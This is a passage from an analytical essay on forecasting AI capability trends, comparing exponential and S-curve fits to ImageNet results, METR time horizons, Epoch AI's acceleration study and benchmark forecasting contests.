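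| Average of 14 eye doctors | 82% | 95% | 4.5 |

Performance on this measure barely improved for twenty years, then jumped sharply when Google applied deep learning. Object detection followed a similar pattern. The systems used different sets of photographs and sometimes targeted different stages of the disease, so small differences between their results mean little. The last jump is probably too large for these mismatches alone to explain.

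Johnson says the climb from just below expert level to slightly above it took around ten years, but the dates on the same page, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. The specificity of Google's system was also a little below the doctors' average, and its lead comes from missing far fewer diseased eyes.

Clinics were harder than stored photographs. The trial behind the first US clearance of such a system, in 2018, tested it on 900 patients in ordinary medical practices. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to Retinal Physician's *ai screening for diabetic retinopathy*. The log-odds of those two figures sum to 4.2, below both Google's earlier result and the doctors' average, though Google's system was a different one. In a later study in Thailand, a system matched specialists but rejected 8% to 39% of the images as too low in quality.

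### Capability scales that sped up

Researchers can put language models on a scale without a ceiling, even though most tests don't have the models play rated games against one another. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four such measures: Epoch's own capabilities index, built like Ho and colleagues' scale; METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time; an index of mathematics tests; and an index of the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2.

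The mathematics index removes the ceiling by applying item response theory to each model's answers on individual questions. The WeirdML index works the same way, but the researchers first adjusted the scores for guessing and for the highest possible score on each question. They put the time horizons on a logarithmic scale, so a steady rate of doubling becomes a straight line.

Epoch AI then tried eight curves on each measure:

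- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning models and other models
- a line with at most one bend
- five curves that get steeper over time, from a slight upward bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date

To choose between them, the researchers fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date and measured its error over the following six months. They then added the next result and repeated this. The test is harder than Krakauer's because fitting the noise in past data doesn't help a flexible curve predict later results. They also checked that the conclusion didn't depend on how often companies released models, since frequent releases can look like faster progress.

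On every measure except WeirdML, progress accelerated relative to a single line fitted from 2023 onwards. The pair of lines fit best overall. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, started well above the older models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the steeper curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the study can't establish an exact rate.

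This resembles what happened on ImageNet after AlexNet, where a new method also brought both a jump and a steeper trend. "Reasoning" is a looser label than "convolutional", though. Companies began using more computation for each answer at around the same time as they began using more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and the study can't separate the effects of these changes.

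The acceleration may also be limited to certain subjects. The three measures on which it appeared lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. That makes these subjects easy to train for with reinforcement learning, and AI companies have tried to improve their models at them. WeirdML also involves programming, but it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a change there.

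None of the eight curves levels off towards a ceiling. A bend or a second line could have captured a slowdown, but the study never tested an S-curve against the other curves. It provides good evidence that progress sped up on three measures, but weak evidence about whether that progress will eventually flatten.

Krakauer's data give some independent support. He reduced the scores of 19 models on the five tests to one general factor, which accounted for 90% of the variation between models and also rose faster from about mid-2024. Because he built the factor from ordinary percentages, it still has a ceiling, and the two best models in his sample had already reached the top of his scale.

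Bounded scores outside vision also level off, including a chess program's expected score against Kasparov. The systems can keep improving after that point. Chess programs passed the best human in 2006 and gained another 684 rating points by 2023. Language models' progress on Epoch AI's scales sped up while their scores on many tests were nearing the maximum.

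## Forecasting from part of an S-curve

The early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about where the curve will level off. With an adjustable ceiling L, the logistic curve is

$$f(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}.$$

Long before the midpoint t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so

$$f(t) \approx L\,e^{k(t-t_0)} = \left(L\,e^{-kt_0}\right)e^{kt}.$$

The ceiling L and the midpoint now appear only as a single combined number in the bracket. Doubling L and moving the midpoint later by ln 2/k leaves that number unchanged, so early data can't distinguish a low ceiling with an early midpoint from a high ceiling with a late one.

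At any date, the S-curve is below the pure exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1% below at a hundredth of the ceiling, 10% below at a tenth, and 50% below at the midpoint. If measurements are uncertain by 10%, noise hides the bend until the record is well past a tenth of the ceiling.

These three curves all start at about 1 and at first double every year:

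| Ceiling | Midpoint | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Year 6.6 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 3.85 | 7.41 | 39 | 91 |
| 1,000 | Year 10.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.98 | 7.94 | 60 | 506 |
| 10,000 | Year 13.3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 7.99 | 64 | 929 |

The curves differ by at most about 7% through year 3, and a small change in the growth rate would make that gap even smaller. By year 10, the highest curve is ten times the lowest.

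### ImageNet as it looked in 2013

The problem is milder for percentage scores because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose that at the end of 2013 a forecaster fitted two least-squares lines to the winning ImageNet results so far, one in raw accuracy and one in log-odds. The table shows the forecasts converted back to top-5 errors.

| Results used | Scale | Forecast for 2015 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
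| 2010–2013 | Raw accuracy | 0.0% | −11.8% |
| 2010–2013 | Log-odds | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 2011–2013 | Raw accuracy | −3.1% | −17.2% |
| 2011–2013 | Log-odds | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 2012–2013 | Raw accuracy | 2.4% | −7.0% |
| 2012–2013 | Log-odds | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| What happened | | 3.57% | 2.25% |

The raw line predicts 100% accuracy in 2015 and 112% in 2017. The log-odds line misses by 1.1 to 2.4 points in 2015, depending on the year it starts from, and by less than one point in 2017. That success is partly luck. The line through all four results rises by 0.38 a year, while the actual record rose by 0.64 a year until 2015 and by 0.24 afterwards, so the line's underestimate of the early pace and overestimate of the later pace partly cancelled out.

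The log-odds forecasts also assume a ceiling of 100%, which the forecaster couldn't have learned from the curve. The same kind of line fitted with a 95% ceiling typically misses the four known results by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for a 100% ceiling. With only four results, two of them from slightly different tests, that difference can't show which ceiling is right. But the line with the 95% ceiling predicts an error rate of 6.0% for 2017, more than twice the true figure.

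### METR's time horizon

A dispute in 2026 turned on the same problem, this time with a measure that has no upper limit. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Their organisation, METR, has skilled people do most of the tasks against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits the chance of success as

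$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big),$$

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of two hours and, say, β = 0.7, a model would complete 62% of one-hour tasks and 81% of fifteen-minute ones. This logistic curve runs across task lengths for a single model. It implies nothing about the shape of progress over the years.

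The horizon measures difficulty, and models usually finish much faster than people do. It is also an average over uneven results. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

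Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A straight line fits the logarithms of the horizons extremely well, but an S-curve with a distant ceiling would fit just as well. METR rejects a logistic trend because it sees no slowdown yet. It also notes that when a logistic curve is fitted to only its left-hand side, small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

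### An inflection point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. They presented the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and didn't claim it was a rigorous forecast.

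The data could produce such a definite date because Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon in minutes. On that scale, the results since late 2024 rose in nearly a straight line. A logistic curve is nearly straight only around its middle, so the program put the middle there, and a handful of recent models determined the date.

The scale also makes the fit errors hard to compare. METR's line minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so it treats a 20% miss as equally bad for every model. In minutes, a 20% miss on a five-minute horizon gives a squared error of 1, and a 20% miss on a 150-minute horizon gives 900. Ge and colleagues scored all the curves in minutes:

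| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizon in minutes | 27 |
| Two multiplied S-curves | Success on each task | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithm of horizon | 340 |
| Two multiplied splines | Success on each task | 512 |
| Two multiplied exponentials | Success on each task | 2,875 |

The single S-curve comes first on the one measure that its fit was designed to minimise. The model in the bottom row becomes METR's own curve if its second exponential shrinks to nothing, so it is flexible enough to do about as well as METR's line. Its error is more than eight times larger because its fitting procedure optimised a different measure. Two fits that both assume exponential growth can therefore differ this much in error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that all the errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves.

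Their second model is more interesting than the single curve. It treats the horizon as a product,

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big),$$

where d is the release date, b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and both follow S-curves. For models that don't reason step by step, the r term is zero. The γs set the size of each contribution. When factors multiply, their growth rates add, so a new technology in its steep phase can keep the total rising while an older one levels off. On this account, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, reasoning would pass its own in June 2026, and without another breakthrough the trend would then flatten.

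Ge and colleagues also prove a result about a simpler product of k equal S-curves, with inflection points α apart. It grows like e^(kx) before the first inflection. Between the first and the last it roughly follows

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k-\frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^{2}\right),$$

and then it levels off. The paper calls the middle phase "squared exponential growth", which sounds like acceleration, but the square has a minus sign. The growth rate there is k − x/α, so each technology that passes its inflection takes one unit off the rate. A plain product of logistic curves can only slow down on a logarithmic scale. The fitted model escapes this because of the "1 +" in its reasoning term, which allows reasoning to start small and then speed the total up.

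### What METR measured next

The single S-curve had its inflection point in mid-2025, when the leading models had horizons of about two hours. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this one's ceiling was roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers. METR had added the model to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint.

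| Model | METR published | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The last figure is from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary. METR first estimated 14.5 hours, before it corrected a mistake in its calculations in March.

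The exponential forecast was also clearly too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level would have given a little over four hours in February 2026, about a third of what METR measured, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in January. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that change, put recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

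METR reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which described the January revision, that even the new set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. If a model completes nearly every task, the set can no longer be used to find the task length at which its success rate falls to half. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

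METR responded with a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Models also had to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

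None of this refutes the multiplied S-curves, which follow METR's exponential closely until July 2026. A logistic curve has reached half its ceiling at its inflection point, so it can't quite double after that. The reasoning factor reaches that point in June 2026 and the base factor is already past its own, so the model allows less than a fourfold rise in the horizon after June 2026. If the record horizon grew tenfold a year, it would pass that limit in about seven months. At the old rate of doubling every seven months, it would take 14. The unusually large gains of early 2026 already count against the fitted curve, but 2027 will provide a fair test of the idea behind it.

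### "About as long again"

Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that every exponential trend ends, but denies that it ends when somebody happens to be analysing it. His examples are United Nations forecasts that kept expecting falling birth rates to stabilise, energy forecasts that expected solar installations to level off year after year, and the Wharton team's curve. He chose these because they are famous failures, so they show that such forecasts can predict a levelling-off far too early, but not how often they do. He also gives one trend that did stop, the airspeed record, which levelled off at around 3,500 km/h after three or four generations of engine.

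For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the expectation that it will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The mathematics is short. If the analyst arrives at a random moment in the trend's life, the share of that life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For a trend of age T, the chance that it lasts at least another r years is then

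$$P(\text{remaining} > r) = \frac{T}{T+r}.$$

This probability is 50% at r = T. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, so he expects it to last seven more years, with a 2/9 (22%) chance of less than two. The seven-year forecast has to be a median, because the mean of this distribution is infinite. An 80% interval for the remaining life of a seven-year-old trend is wide, running from nine months to 63 years.

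ImageNet's fast period, from the 2011 result to the 2015 one, illustrates how the rule performs. At the end of 2012, the rule would have predicted one more year at the new pace, which in fact lasted three more. At the end of 2013, it would have correctly predicted two more years. At the end of 2014, it would have predicted three, but only one remained. Any finished trend will produce this pattern, with forecasts that are too short in its first half and too long in its second, so a single record can't confirm or refute the rule. Testing it would take many trends, sampled at dates unrelated to how they were behaving, but analysts tend to write about a trend when something about it catches their attention.

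The choice of starting date matters more than the formula:

| Trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning since AlexNet | 14 years | 12.5% |
| Language models since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons since 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

All three are defensible descriptions of "the trend". Another limitation is that the rule estimates when a pattern will change, but not whether progress will then speed up or slow down. The last change in the time horizon series was a speed-up.

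Alexander's advice is still sound as a default. Someone who expects AI progress to level off soon should have a reason beyond the curve itself.

### The case for levelling off

One such reason is an input that can't keep growing at its recent rate. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the pace will drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% multiplies its computation for reinforcement learning by 50 without increasing its total computing budget, but after that the share can at most double. This is a reason to expect a slower exponential rather than a plateau, so growth that was "still exponential" in November 2026 doesn't contradict it.

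Another argument is that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR-style extrapolations with data on the real work that models do inside AI companies. He estimates that models complete tasks with 80% success at lengths of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart give lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the task length at 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

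OpenAI's figures look much less like a slowdown. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both accounts may be right. A logistic curve through each month's two figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 130 in October, but the 80% horizon at only 13 and 16 minutes. By this fit, success on long tasks improved greatly while reliability on short ones hardly changed. The 80% figures are rough because they are extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more, though the October one matches Naam's. A forecaster who sees levelling off at one success rate should check another before drawing conclusions.

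Judgment is the third area where progress might stall. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and gains there could continue for years without making AI better at choosing good research questions.

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That makes an imminent plateau hard to defend. A slowdown in particular kinds of work, or on tasks that require high reliability, is more plausible.

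### How forecasts of test scores turned out

In August 2021, the research group of the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest on four benchmarks, two of them in vision. One was the accuracy of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures that an attacker had altered. The other was Something Something v2, a test of recognising actions in short videos. The remaining two were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Some 60 to 70 forecasters gave probability distributions for the record on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool per benchmark. These were the results for the first year:

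| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CIFAR-10 pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.45 |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |

The vision forecasts were much better than those for MMLU and MATH. Forecasters overestimated progress on robustness, where the best score had been 65.9% in 2020 and had barely moved, and slightly underestimated progress on video. Both outcomes were towards the edges of the forecast distributions but inside the 90% intervals, while the MMLU and MATH outcomes fell outside theirs.

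The forecasters' largest error was on MATH, the test with the lowest starting score. The best score was 6.9% when they began, and their median forecast reached 52% only in 2025, a pace Steinhardt had thought surprisingly fast. Models reached that level in 2022, on the day the first forecasts came due. Low pay could explain some of the error, as could the contest's website, which was awkward to use and limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt also paid a separate team with a strong track record to forecast MATH for 2026 without that limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 distribution.

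Four outcomes in one year are too few to conclude that forecasters generally underestimate AI, and other records are mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an older survey of AI experts, whose median forecast was that a system would sort previously unknown objects into classes by mid-2020. The article dated the achievement to 2021 but warned that such dates are subjective. For benchmarks in AI research, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast mostly accurate. Karpathy's forecast for CIFAR-10 was another underestimate.

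In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI predicted language models' scores from training computation and tested the predictions on models trained with ten times more computation. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. The combined score is smoother because it averages over tasks whose steep sections come at different points, whereas the score on a single task can stay near its floor in all the earlier data.

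Near the floor, a test may not detect the progress a forecaster needs to see. Suppose one system has a true accuracy of 0.1% and another 0.5%, and both gain one unit of log-odds a year. On a 100-question test, the first has a 90% chance of scoring zero and the second a 61% chance, yet the second will reach 50% accuracy about 19 months earlier. Using a larger test or giving partial credit would improve the forecast more than choosing a better curve to fit.

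### What a forecaster can do

A forecast first needs an unbounded scale, as the ImageNet forecasts show, but the steps on such a scale can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are about as hard for AI as two-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The similar difficulty of short tasks may explain some of the rapid growth of 2024, but it can't explain the rise from two hours to 12. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so whether progress is "exponential" depends on the measure. Forecasters can avoid this problem by converting the forecast into a concrete result, such as the share of a given set of tasks that models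 will complete by a given date.

The growth rate can also be estimated more reliably than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

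Forecasters should then test a curve on results that weren't used to fit it, as Epoch AI did with its six-month test. The test has to reach as far ahead as the forecast. A forecaster who fitted the ImageNet results up to 2013 and checked the fit against 2014 would have chosen the raw scale over log-odds, because the raw line predicted an error rate of 5.9%, the log-odds line predicted 8.6%, and the winner had 6.66%. That would have been the wrong choice, because the raw line lost its advantage within a year.

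Forecasters need to estimate the ceiling from evidence other than the curve. In 2013, curves with ceilings of 95% and 100% fitted the four available ImageNet results about equally well. A forecaster could have learned more about the ceiling from an afternoon of looking at the images than from any curve through those four points. The organisers' hand check of the labels missed many errors, but it still indicated a top-5 ceiling well above 95%, and the 2017 winner's accuracy of 97.75% confirmed this.
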